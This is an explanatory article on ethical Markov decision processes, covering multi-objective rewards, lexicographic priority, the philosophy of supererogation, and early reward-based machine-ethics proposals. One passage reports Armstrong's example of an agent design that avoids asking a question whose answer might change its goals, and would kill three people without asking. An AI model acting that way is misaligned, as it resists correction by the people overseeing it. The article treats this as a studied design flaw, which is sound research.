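# Ethical Markov decision processes with normative and evaluative rewards

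## Rewards, policies and multiple objectives

An ethical Markov decision process is a mathematical model for training a software agent to do a task while meeting moral demands. The agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The model defines three rewards: one for the agent's own task, a normative one that penalises broken obligations and prohibitions, and an evaluative one for praiseworthy acts. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* (2021), kept the two moral rewards separate so that an agent would not accumulate praiseworthy acts while disregarding some of its duties. But before the agent starts to learn, their method multiplies both moral rewards by a weight and adds them to the task reward, so the agent receives only a single number. This raises the questions of which behaviours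 count as ethical under the combined reward and whether separating the moral rewards changes the answer.

### One reward

The vocabulary for that question comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave by acting and collecting rewards. Its standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, a probability for each starting state, and a discount factor. A state describes the situation at one moment. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes a given action in a given state, and the reward function gives the number the agent receives for that step.

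"Markov" means that each transition depends only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. For example, if a robot may enter a room only once, the state must record whether it has already entered.

A delivery robot stands at a garden gate with a parcel for the house. The short route to the door takes two steps, and the second crosses a flower bed. The route around the bed takes three steps. The robot receives a reward of 10 for the step that reaches the door and −1 for every other step, and the run ends at the door. In this example, the states are the robot's positions and the actions are its moves.

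A policy is a rule that specifies which action the agent takes in each state. "Cut across the bed" and "keep to the path" are two policies for the robot. A policy can also involve chance, such as sending the robot across the bed one time in a hundred.

To compare policies we need a number for each, and the discount factor, written γ, helps to supply it. It lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks a reward a little more for every step the agent has to wait for it. The value of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the rewards that the agent collects by following it:

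V = E[r_1 + γ r_2 + γ² r_3 + …]

where r_1 is the reward for the first step, r_2 the reward for the second, and E stands for the average over whatever chance is involved. With γ = 0.9 the two routes work out as follows.

- Across the bed: −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8
- Around by the path: −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2

Neither sum involves chance. If a wheelbarrow blocked the short way half the time and added one step to the robot's trip, the value of that policy would be the average of 8 and 6.2, or 7.1.

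An optimal policy is one with the highest value. Every MDP of this sort has at least one, and Roijers and colleagues cite a classical theorem that some optimal policy is always both deterministic (it never chooses actions at random) and stationary (its choice depends only on the current state). This makes the search much easier, because a finite MDP has only finitely many such policies, though the number is often enormous.

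### Several rewards

So far crossing the flower bed carries no penalty, and the optimal policy goes straight across it. Suppose the designer adds a second reward of −4 for the step across the bed and 0 for every other step. The model is now a multi-objective MDP. Only the reward function has changed: it returns a list of numbers, one for each objective. Each policy therefore has a vector of values instead of a single value. The penalty comes at the second step, so its discounted value is 0.9 × (−4) = −3.6. The short way has the vector (8, −3.6) and the path has (6.2, 0).

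If each policy has a single value, any two policies can be ranked or tied. If each has a vector of values, there may be no answer to which is better, as when the short way is better for speed but worse for the flowers. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that the values then give only a partial order over policies, and that identifying an optimal policy requires further information about how to weigh or rank the objectives.

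One way to supply that information is linear scalarisation, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) calls by far the most popular method for multi-objective MDPs. The designer chooses a weight for each objective, multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Only the ratio between the weights affects which policy scores highest, so we can fix the weight of the robot's own task at 1 and write w for the weight on the flowers. The short way then scores 8 − 3.6w, and the path scores 6.2 whatever w is. The two scores are equal when w = 0.5.

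| Policy | Task value | Flower value | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.5 | Score at w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the bed | 8 | −3.6 | 8 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| Around by the path | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 6.2 |

The best policy switches abruptly from trampling the flowers to sparing them as the weight rises past 0.5. This threshold, and so whether a weight counts as high or low, depends on the scale of the rewards being weighted. Setting the penalty at −40 would lower the threshold to 0.05, and a larger reward for speed would raise it.

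Weighting and adding the values gives the same result as weighting and adding the rewards at every step, so the robot can receive the combined reward. The problem is then an ordinary MDP again, and any standard method for learning from one reward, such as Q-learning, will work.

That convenience is a large part of the appeal. Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, give it as their reason for reducing the ethical problem to a single reward. Q-learning itself is simple enough to describe in full. The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, which estimates the discounted reward still to come if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible afterwards. After every step it updates the entry it has just used:

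Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α (r + γ max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose w = 0.5, so the step across the flower bed earns a reward of 10 − 2 = 8, and suppose α = 0.5 and every table entry starts at 0. The run ends at the door, so there are no later rewards to add. The entry for crossing the bed moves from 0 to 4 the first time, then to 6, then to 7, and so on towards 8. The agent doesn't need the transition probabilities. If it keeps trying every action in every state, and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table converges to the correct values with probability 1. Taking the action with the highest entry in each state is then an optimal policy.

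Hayes and colleagues object to writing a single reward from the start, even if all the objectives are eventually combined into one number. They describe the usual practice as "a semi-blind manual process", in which engineers tend to guess at a reward, watch what the agent does, and adjust. Engineers also end up deciding trade-offs that other people should make, and many people may find it unacceptable to merge ethical and economic outcomes at all. Finally, a single number explains very little about a decision afterwards. In their example, a household robot has smashed a vase and is asked why it did not swerve. With one value per policy, it can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. With separate values, it could report that swerving would have made damage to the vase very unlikely but raised the chance of running into the dog by 0.5%, an explanation the owner can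 dispute.

These arguments for writing the objectives down separately hold even if a weighted sum comes later. A weighted sum also has a limitation, because some policies never score highest under any weights. Roijers and colleagues illustrate this with a mining company that can dig at a site with one mineral, a site with another, or a site with some of both. Suppose the sites yield 10 tonnes of the first mineral, 10 tonnes of the second, and 4 tonnes of each, respectively. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, the mixed site always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. An owner might reasonably prefer the mixed site, perhaps to keep two sets of customers happy, but no choice of weights will express that preference. Tossing a coin between the two richer sites would give 5 tonnes of each mineral on average, but an owner who digs only once would still get only one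 mineral. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, also note that the linear sum is simple to implement but may miss the behaviour its designers intended.

### Strict priority

Sometimes the designer does not want to trade one objective off against another. A lexicographic order ranks policies by the first objective and uses each later objective only to break any ties that remain. For example, if the first number has priority, a policy with values (1, 0) ranks above one with values (0, 1000).

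Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give Isaac Asimov's three Laws of Robotics as an example of a task with this structure, since some laws take absolute precedence over others. They see no straightforward way to express such a task as a single reward without at some point giving the agent a reason to put a less important objective first. Their algorithms keep a separate estimate for each reward. The agent narrows its choice to the actions that are best for the first reward, within a small tolerance, then picks among those by the second, and so on.

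A strict priority and a large weight can choose the same best policy but rank other policies differently. If flowers come first and speed second, the robot's best policy is to keep to the path, which is also the best policy for any w above 0.5. A robot that never leaves the gate harms no flowers but receives −1 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −10. The lexicographic order ranks this robot above the one that crosses the bed. With w = 1 it ranks below, at −10 against 4.4, and it ranks above only when w exceeds 5.

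Raising the weight further does not make the weighted score agree with the lexicographic order, because policies can involve chance. Suppose the robot keeps to the path except for one run in a hundred, when it cuts across the bed. Even with w = 100, this policy scores about 2.6, while standing still scores −10. The lexicographic order still prefers standing still because it never harms a flower. For any larger weight, the two rankings still disagree if the robot cuts across the bed rarely enough.

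Skalse and Abate (2024) prove the general result in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of all policies by several objectives only if that ranking is equivalent to a linear weighting of the rewards. No linear weighting is equivalent to a lexicographic order when at least two of the rewards matter and do not simply duplicate or reverse each other. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) shows more broadly that no scoring function of any shape can represent a lexicographic order over quantities that vary continuously, although one can for whole numbers.

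The results above concern the complete ranking of policies. It is much easier to ensure only that the right policy ranks first. Skalse and Abate observe that for any deterministic stationary policy, some reward makes it optimal. For linear programs, which maximise or minimise a linear quantity under linear constraints, it is also well known that a weighted sum with a sufficiently large constant has exactly the same optimal solutions as the lexicographic version (*Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems*, 2025). Since a finite discounted MDP can be written as a linear program, a large enough weight works there too, provided that the agent finds the optimum.

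That proviso is why Skalse and Abate care about the rest of the ranking. In a complex environment it is often impossible to find the optimal policy, so it matters how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training might produce. If the robot never discovers the path around the bed, a weight of 1 will teach it to trample the flowers, while under the lexicographic order it would stay at the gate.

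## Duty and praiseworthiness in moral philosophy

The delivery robot's second reward could only penalise it for crossing the flower bed. A robot that kept to the path would score 0, whether or not it also stopped to stand a fallen flowerpot upright. Most of us would call righting the pot a good deed, though not a duty. Moral philosophers have argued since the late 1950s about whether such deeds form a separate class. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues draw on that debate when they judge actions on two dimensions, one for what is obligatory or forbidden and one for what deserves praise or blame.

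### A fourth class of acts

The traditional scheme in moral philosophy classifies acts as obligatory (paying a debt), forbidden (theft), or merely permitted (tying your right shoe before your left). J. O. Urmson argued in "Saints and Heroes" (1958) that this scheme has no proper place for some of the acts we admire most.

Pybus, in *'Saints and Heroes'* (1982), a reply that borrows Urmson's title, restates his argument with two examples. A soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save the others, and a doctor volunteers to work in a plague-ridden city. The soldier may feel that he has to do it, but we could not tell the other soldiers that they should have done the same, or reproach doctors who stay away from the plague. So these acts are not duties, and they are clearly not wrong. They are permitted, but that label puts the soldier's death in the same class as the choice of which shoe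 to tie first. Urmson concluded that there must be a fourth class. He saw duty as the minimum that people need from one another in order to live together, which others can demand like a debt. Above it he placed a realm of ideals, where we can still judge acts morally but cannot demand them.

Philosophers now call acts in the fourth class supererogatory, from the Latin for paying out more than is due. According to David Heyd's *Supererogation* (2002) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Urmson hardly used the word in 1958 and later regretted its success. By 1988 he thought it had merely produced "a new over-simple tetrachotomy", a division into four as crude as the old division into three. He still believed in saintly and heroic acts, but thought they had too little in common with considerateness or ordinary decency to share a label.

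Roderick Chisholm made the scheme more general in "Supererogation and Offence" (1963). He asked whether an act is good or bad to do, and also whether it is good or bad not to do. The answers give the three traditional classes and two more:

- **Obligatory:** good to do and bad not to do
- **Permitted, in the sense of indifferent:** neither good to do nor bad not to do
- **Forbidden:** bad to do and good not to do
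- **Supererogatory:** good to do but not bad not to do
- **Offence:** bad to do but not good not to do

An offence is an act that is bad but permitted, which makes it the negative counterpart of a supererogatory act. Later writers also call such acts suberogatory. One of Heyd's examples is taking too long over a restaurant meal while other people wait for a table. McNamara gives a subtler example in *Supererogation, Inside and Out*. Jack does Jill a favour and waives any claim to one in return. Later, Jill could do him a similar favour without any sacrifice. Jack waived his claim, so she has no obligation to do it, but she seems blameworthy if she refuses and would deserve no particular praise for agreeing.

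Heyd doubts that offences matter much, because the convincing examples are trivial and it is hard to find a villainous act, as bad as the soldier's was good, that morality permits. This doesn't surprise him, since morality prohibits extreme badness before anything else, even though it cannot require extreme goodness of everyone. The ethical MDP cannot penalise an offence in any case, because its normative reward penalises only broken norms and its evaluative reward never falls below zero.

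### Minimum and ideal

Heyd distinguishes the two dimensions by their functions. The deontic part of morality covers duties, prohibitions and rights, and sets the minimal conditions for a just society. Its demands are fairly definite. If you owe ten euros and pay them, you have done all that the debt required. The evaluative part covers goodness, virtue and ideals, which can't be completed in this way, since people could always be more generous than they are.

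Duties apply to everyone, so they cannot require more than people can do. Ideals can exceed that limit, but we can only recommend them. Heyd finds the same distinction in Catholicism, between precepts and counsels. In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells a man to keep the commandments if he wants eternal life, and to sell what he has and give to the poor if he wants to be perfect.

### Why is the best act not required?

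The division leaves a puzzle, which philosophers call the paradox of supererogation. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz, in *Supererogation and the Limits of Reasons*, describe a friend who gave a kidney to a stranger. The argument that she had to do it takes only a few steps:

1. Giving the kidney was morally better than keeping it.
2. If one act is morally better than another, there is more reason to do it.
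3. We are obliged to do whatever we have most reason to do.
4. So the friend was obliged to give the kidney, and keeping it would have been wrong.

Hardly anyone believes the conclusion, but step 3 is hard to give up because we rely on it elsewhere. Suppose you own a scarce drug. Alex needs all of it to survive, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people conclude that you must save the five, and it seems they think so just because saving five lives is better than saving one.

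The donor's own interests might cancel the obligation to give a kidney, but then there would be nothing to admire in giving it. Suppose the stranger's need is a reason of weight 10 for giving and the donor's interests are a reason of weight 10 for keeping it. The reasons are tied, so she may do either, but giving is no better than keeping. The tie is also fragile, because if a safer operation reduced the weight on the donor's side to 9, giving would become a duty.

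Horgan and Timmons (2010) reject step 3. They argue that a moral reason can confer merit on an act without requiring it. In their central case, Olivia learns that her recently widowed neighbour Mary loves baseball but no longer has anyone to go with. Olivia has no great interest in baseball, but it occurs to her that inviting Mary would be nice, and she thinks, "Why not?" Horgan and Timmons compare this with the experience of obligation, in which a person feels a demand. Olivia feels that she has a good reason to invite Mary, but not that she must. If she had not invited her, she could have explained that she didn't feel like it, and nobody would have expected a better excuse.

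Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz use simple arithmetic to show how this would dissolve the paradox. They give each option three scores, for how strongly the reasons favour, justify and require it. One option is better than another if it has a higher favouring score. An option is obligatory if its requiring score is higher than the justifying score of every alternative. An option is permitted if no alternative has a requiring score higher than that option's justifying score.

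Suppose the reasons for inviting Mary have weight 3 and there is no particular reason to stay at home. If reasons always favour, justify and require to the same degree, inviting Mary scores (3, 3, 3) and staying at home scores (0, 0, 0). Olivia must then invite Mary, because the requiring score for inviting her (3) is higher than the justifying score for staying at home (0). If Olivia's reasons only favour the invitation, it scores (3, 0, 0). Inviting Mary is still the better option, but both options are now permitted and neither is obligatory. This result would be impossible if each act had only a single score. *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* likewise concludes that supererogation makes sense only if the grounds of rightness are multi-dimensional.

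This works well for small kindnesses like Olivia's, which Horgan and Timmons had in mind, but badly for rescues. Suppose you could save a hundred children without sacrificing anything. If reasons to help others only ever favour, the rescue scores (100, 0, 0) and you may walk away. Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz consider this a decisive objection to treating all reasons of beneficence this way.

On a modified view, such reasons have some requiring force, but less than their favouring force. Suppose a rescue scores (10, 10, 4). If it would only muddy your suit, doing nothing might score (1, 1, 1), and since 4 is more than 1, you must help. If it would put your life in danger, doing nothing might score (6, 6, 6). The rescue is then optional but still the better act. The view gives the right answers here, though Baron-Schmitt and Muñoz argue that it fails in more complicated cases. They think a complete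 account also needs prerogatives, which make an act permissible without being reasons to do it. One example is a person's freedom to decide what happens to her own body.

### Denying supererogation

One can also keep step 3 and accept the conclusion. Luther and Calvin did so on religious grounds, holding that nobody can do everything God requires, let alone more. Classical utilitarianism can lead to the same conclusion, because it requires people to promote the overall good, with no general exemption when doing so involves sacrifice. *Must We Be Perfect?* (2021) bases its case against supererogation partly on the link between "good" and "ought", and partly on a preference for simpler theories.

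Pybus argues that praising someone morally commits us to the view that people ought to be like that person. In her view, I am confused if I call the soldier's act a moral ideal but feel no obligation of any kind to pursue that ideal. I may like or admire what he did, but I am not making a moral judgment.

This seems to imply that we should all look for grenades to jump on. Pybus replies that we really praise a disposition, in this case courage, which takes different forms in different lives. An agoraphobic person who does the shopping for an elderly neighbour may be as brave as the soldier. Pybus concludes that we all have a duty to be as brave as we can, so very brave acts are not beyond the call of duty.

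Her argument is stronger as an account of character than as a classification of acts. We cannot tell from a duty to be brave which soldier, if any, had to jump, or whether those who did not jump did wrong. Urmson meant his fourth class to answer such questions.

Heyd objects to the link between "good" and "ought" because "ought" has more than one sense. "You ought to see the Caravaggio exhibition" is a recommendation, and someone who stays at home has done nothing wrong, whereas "You ought to attend the next faculty meeting" may state a duty. Whatever is good ought to be done in the recommending sense, but it does not follow that any particular person has a duty to do it. Heyd admits that defenders of supererogation must still explain why personal duty stops where it does, and he sees no decisive argument on any side.

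### How the two kinds of judgment differ

The dispute is about whether an act's being best implies that it is required. Either way, judgments about what is required differ from judgments about what is best, and Berker (2022) sets out five contrasts between them in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*.

Deontic terms such as "required" and "permitted" can be defined by one another. For example, you are required to return a library book exactly when you are not permitted to keep it. No such rule connects evaluative terms. It may be good to spend Saturday at a food bank and also good not to, because your children would like your company.

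Their opposites differ too. An action that isn't permitted is forbidden, but an action that isn't good isn't necessarily bad. Humming in the shower, for example, is neither morally good nor bad.

Good and bad also have a neutral point between them, unlike required and forbidden. If either of two antidotes would save a patient, giving the first is permitted but not required, and it would be odd to call it halfway between required and forbidden.

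What you are required to do depends on the alternatives, as the scarce drug case shows. If Alex is the only patient, you must give her the drug. When the five others need it too, giving it all to Alex is wrong, because you could now do something better, even though saving her life is as good as before.

The last contrast, gradability, bears most directly on rewards. Goodness allows comparisons, superlatives and modifiers. Helping a friend move house is better than holding a door open for her, and a deed can be the best of the day or only somewhat good. Deontic terms allow none of these. One act cannot be more forbidden than another, and no act is the most permitted or slightly required. Berker criticises a psychology experiment that asked people to rate actions from 1 to 7, where 1 meant forbidden, 4 permissible and 7 obligatory. A rating of 3 is hard to interpret, since an act cannot be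 slightly forbidden.

We say that murder is much worse than shoplifting, and courts punish it more heavily. This is compatible with Berker's claim because "worse" is an evaluative word. Both acts are forbidden, and calling murder worse does not imply that it is more forbidden. Similarly, Berker points out that a person with a billion dollars has more money than a person with a million dollars and one cent, but is not more of a millionaire.

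A numerical penalty, by contrast, always has a size. Changing the penalty for crossing the flower bed from −4 to −40 would not make the step more forbidden. If Berker is right, the number must measure something else, such as how bad the step is or how much the designer wants to prevent it.

Using numbers for evaluative rewards also needs some justification. Berker points out that a property can allow comparisons without coming in degrees. If "better than" were sometimes circular (A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A), or if a great many pairs of good deeds could not be compared, goodness would not come in amounts. A reward that adds up praiseworthy acts assumes that it does, and even that opening some number of doors for people is worth as much as helping someone move house.

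The five contrasts show that a theory needs both vocabularies, even if one depends on the other. They do not settle the paradox. Someone who thinks the best act is always required can accept all five, because one property can depend on another without being the same property.

### Praise, blame and motive

So far "good" and "praiseworthy" have been closely linked, but they don't always apply to the same acts. We often praise people for doing their duty when it is difficult or frightening. People can also do more good than duty requires without deserving praise. McNamara imagines someone who rescues an infant from a burning building only because he thinks its nappy contains plans for blowing up a school bus, which he hopes to use. In a milder case, a man who never does more than the minimum misremembers a promise and hands over 15 pounds of wheat instead of the 14 he owes.

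Berker puts "praiseworthy" and "blameworthy" in a third family, which he calls the fitting. In his view, conduct is praiseworthy if praise suits it, which is a separate matter from whether praise is permitted or required. He draws an analogy with a lovable cat at a rescue centre. Nobody is required to love the cat, but calling it lovable means more than that people are allowed to love it.

A reward for taking an action in a state can reflect the fact that someone was rescued, but it can reflect the rescuer's motive only if the state includes that motive. In an ethical MDP, "praiseworthy" therefore has to mean something like "praiseworthy when done for ordinary reasons".

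The table below makes the same simplification by assuming that everyone acts from a decent motive. As McNamara notes, philosophers usually assume that praiseworthy acts are permissible, so the cell for forbidden but praiseworthy acts is empty. The cell for obligatory but blameworthy acts is also empty, because a person who does her duty for decent reasons does not deserve blame. The restaurant example belongs in the table only if Chisholm was right that some bad acts are permitted.

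| Status of the act | Doing it earns praise | Doing it earns neither | Doing it earns blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Owning up to a costly mistake at work | Paying for your groceries | None |
| Permitted but not required | Taking a widowed neighbour to a baseball game | Tying your right shoe before your left | Lingering at a restaurant table while others wait |
| Forbidden | None | Taking a stranger's umbrella by honest mistake | Shoplifting |

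## Early proposals to teach ethics through rewards, 2015 to 2019

The researchers who first tried to teach moral conduct through rewards made little use of these distinctions. Most were computer scientists with a more practical worry, that a machine may encounter a situation for which nobody has written a rule.

Machine ethics had relied mainly on logic, as Knoks and Slavkovik point out in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. In 2015, for example, Briggs and Scheutz described a robot that checked each command against a set of logical conditions and rejected any that would violate one of its principles. MedEthEx, a 2006 program for medical dilemmas, began with a list of duties and learned from solved cases which duty should take priority when two conflicted. In *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016) objected that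 people had to supply the rules or duties for such systems in advance. A robot like Briggs and Scheutz's could not reason about a condition missing from its list.

Knoks and Slavkovik reconstruct the appeal of reinforcement learning roughly as follows: moral good and evil are further goals that a user can specify, so a designer can express them in a reward function and leave the rest to standard algorithms. The ethical problem is then to find the right rewards. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers tried to derive these from stories, demonstrations, everyday behaviour and people's answers to questions.

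### Asking what people value

Stuart Armstrong posed the problem with a deliberately absurd example in "Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents" (2015). An agent does not know whether it is ethical to bake people cakes or to kill them, and it gives each possibility a probability of one half. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion who knows the answer. The cake is worth 1 if baking is ethical, the three deaths are worth 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice is worth 0.

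The agent should ask, but Armstrong showed that one natural design may not. In this design, the agent scores its options by averaging the possible utility functions, weighted by their current probabilities. Baking then scores 0.5 and killing scores 1.5. If the agent asked, it would have an even chance of hearing "cake" and baking, or hearing "death" and killing. Under its current weights, asking therefore scores 1 on average, less than killing three people without asking, so the agent avoids a question whose answer might change its goals.

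The design has another weakness if the agent keeps its beliefs about ethics separate from its beliefs about the rest of the world. The agent could then be certain that its companion would say "cake" and still assign a probability of one half to killing being ethical.

Abel and colleagues avoided both problems by treating what is ethical as a hidden fact about the world. Their model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which is an MDP whose state the agent cannot see directly. The agent receives observations that depend on the state, and it uses them to update a belief, written b(s), about how probable each state s is. The value of a policy is its average over the states the agent might be in:

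V = Σ b(s) V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the policy if the true state is s. In Cake or Death there are two such states, one in which baking is ethical and one in which killing is.

| Policy | If baking is ethical | If killing is ethical | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then act on the answer | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking is now the best policy. The hidden state determines what each act is worth, and an answer changes only the agent's estimate of that state, so the agent gains nothing by staying ignorant. Asking delays the reward by one step, so with a discount factor γ it is worth 2γ, but it remains the best choice for any γ above 0.75.

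The agent gets its morals entirely from its companion, and it will kill three people if the companion tells it to. The rewards also include no penalty for wrongful killing. If the companion were away, the agent would kill, because killing has a value of 1.5 and baking a cake has a value of only 0.5. A penalty of 3 for wrongful killing would lower the value of killing to 0, and the agent would bake a cake instead. Caution about a grave wrong therefore has to be built into the reward values, because the POMDP does not supply it.

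Abel and colleagues' own problem, Burning Room, is less absurd. A person asks a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. If there is a fire, the short way leads through it, with a 70% chance of destroying the robot. The long way avoids the flames, but the object has a 5% chance of burning before the robot gets there. The robot does not know whether the person cares more about the object or about the robot. It shouldn't risk itself for a can of soda, but perhaps it should for a pet. The rewards are:

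- 10 for saving the object by the short way, or 6 by the long way
- −10 if the fire destroys the object
- −20 if the fire destroys the robot and the person cares more about the robot, or −5 if the person cares more about the object
- −0.5 for asking

Without a fire, the short way is worth 10 and the long way 6, so the robot simply takes the short way. Abel and colleagues give these values for the case of a fire:

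| Policy in a fire | Person cares more about the robot | Person cares more about the object |
|---|---|---|
| Take the short way | −11 | 6.5 |
| Take the long way | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Ask, then choose | −0.5 + 5.7γ | −0.5 + 6.5γ |

They conclude that in a fire the robot should ask first. That depends on how likely the robot already thinks it is that the person cares more about the object, and they do not specify this probability. If it is 50% and there is no discounting (γ = 1), asking is worth 5.6, slightly less than the 5.7 for taking the long way without asking. By these figures, asking is best only if the probability is between 62.5% and about 97%.

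The figures also rest on inconsistent assumptions. The value −11 is calculated as if the object is lost when the robot burns, while 6.5 is calculated as if the robot still saves it, and 5.7 leaves out the penalty for the 5% chance of losing the object. If the short way always saves the object and the missing penalty is included, asking is slightly better at even odds, by 5.35 to 5.2. If the object always burns with the robot, the long way is better whatever the person prefers, so there is no reason to ask.

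Burning Room has no separate moral reward. A single reward function assigns positive and negative amounts for speed, the object and the robot, and the ethical question is how large one of those amounts is. Abel and colleagues point out that the agent will seek moral information only when it doesn't have to give up too much reward to get it. For example, it would not carry out horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are wrong. But this protection works only if the agent already suspects that the experiments are very wrong.

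Asking stands in for more realistic ways of learning, such as feedback from people or inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Abel and colleagues left open whose values the agent should learn when its teachers disagree. Computation was also an obstacle, because no algorithm can find the optimal policy for every POMDP that runs forever, and even those with a fixed number of steps are intractable in general.

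### Learning from stories

Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison used stories as a source of values for their system Quixote. Georgia Tech's press release, *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), presents stories as a substitute for the missing "user manual" for being human. Riedl's earlier system, Scheherazade, had crowdsourced story plots from the internet and worked out how events normally unfold. Quixote converted the result into rewards. According to Popular Science's *How Can We Teach Morals To Robots?*, Quixote rewarded an agent for decisions that matched the good behaviour in the stories and punished it for decisions that did not.

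R&D World's *Reading Robots May Learn Society's Ways* describes a robot that must pick up a prescription as quickly as possible. It could rob the pharmacy and run, or it could deal politely with the pharmacist. A reward for speed alone may favour robbery. In stories about collecting a prescription, people typically deal politely with the pharmacist, so rewards drawn from those stories favour doing the same. These rewards do not rule out robbery altogether, and Riedl and Harrison expected their agent to avoid psychotic-looking behaviour "except under the most extreme circumstances".

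Quixote used both positive and negative rewards, but the positive ones were for following the usual script. This included ordinary behavior that few people would praise, such as a customer not robbing a pharmacy.

### Comparing the agent with people

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, wanted to spare designers the work of listing every ethical situation. Someone building a shopping robot, for example, should be able to concentrate on shopping without also writing rewards for helping lost children or reporting wet floors. Wu and Lin assumed that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are trying to do. The robot could therefore learn ethical behaviour from records of people walking, jogging or wandering about, even if none of them were shopping. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018), in *Building Ethics into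 Artificial Intelligence*, found this division of labour attractive because designers would not need to be well versed in ethics.

The method, ethics shaping, adds an extra reward H to the task reward at every step. It first estimates from the records how probable each action is for a person in each state. It then compares these probabilities with the agent's own:

- If people hardly ever take an action, and the agent is more likely to take it than they are, H = −c_n D.
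- If people nearly always take an action, and the agent is less likely to take it than they are, H = c_p D.
- Otherwise H = 0.

The designer sets the thresholds for "hardly ever" and "nearly always", and the constants c_n and c_p, which control the size of penalties and bonuses. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D = Σ p(a) ln(p(a) / q(a))

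where p(a) is the agent's probability of taking action a, q(a) is the human probability, and the sum runs over the available actions. It is zero when the two sets are the same.

Suppose the delivery robot at the garden gate crosses the flower bed 60% of the time, and people cross it 2% of the time. Then D = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.02) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.98), or about 1.68. With c_n = 1, the robot loses 1.68 for stepping on the flowers. Once training has reduced its crossings to 10%, D and the penalty both fall to about 0.08. The size of the penalty therefore depends on how much the robot's habits differ from people's, not on how much damage it does to the flowers.

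Wu and Lin ran three tests with SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next. In each test, they compared an agent that received only the task reward with one that also received ethics shaping.

In Grab a Milk, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 grid from one corner to a carton of milk in the opposite corner. It receives 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. The grid also contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, while moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. The task reward does not depend on the babies, so all 48,620 of the shortest routes, each 18 steps long, earn the same amount. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to avoid quiet babies and comfort crying ones, and this did not significantly slow its learning. It comforted more babies than the simulated people whose behaviour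 it had learned from. Those people responded only to babies next to them, but the robot could plan a route past several.

In Driving and Avoiding, the agent drives a car that is faster than the surrounding traffic. The task reward is -20 for a collision and 0.5 for driving straight on. Injured cats lie in some of the lanes, but hitting them does not affect the task reward. Over 150 runs, the shaped agent hit significantly fewer cats. There was no significant difference in collisions or total task reward, even though the agent had learned from simulated drivers who put avoiding cats ahead of avoiding other cars.

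In Driving and Rescuing, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the agent rescues them by driving through their positions, which takes no time. This is harder than avoiding cats, because the agent can avoid a cat by moving to any free lane but can reach a person only by moving to the person's lane. Ethics shaping significantly increased the number of rescues and made task performance slightly worse, though collisions hardly changed.

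All the "human" behaviour in these tests was synthetic. In Grab a Milk, for example, Wu and Lin generated random walks and added the rules that people avoid quiet babies and go to crying ones next to them, each with a probability of 0.95. The tests show that ethics shaping can recover rules that someone has put into the data, but not that records of real people contain such rules in a usable form. Wu and Lin also reported the best results they found after trying different values of c_n, c_p and other settings, so some of the balance between the task and the ethics came from tuning.

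### Switching between two policies

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, kept the task and the ethics separate for longer. They used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. After eating a special pellet, Pac-Man can briefly eat the ghosts too, for 200 points each. They treated eating ghosts as something society disapproves of, and their agent had to learn this from examples of play.

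The examples here were synthetic as well, generated by an agent that lost 1,000 points for every ghost it ate and moved at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. Inverse reinforcement learning on 100 of these games recovered a reward with a large penalty for eating ghosts. An agent trained on that reward averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and 1,269 points per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. An agent trained on the ordinary game score averaged 1,676.

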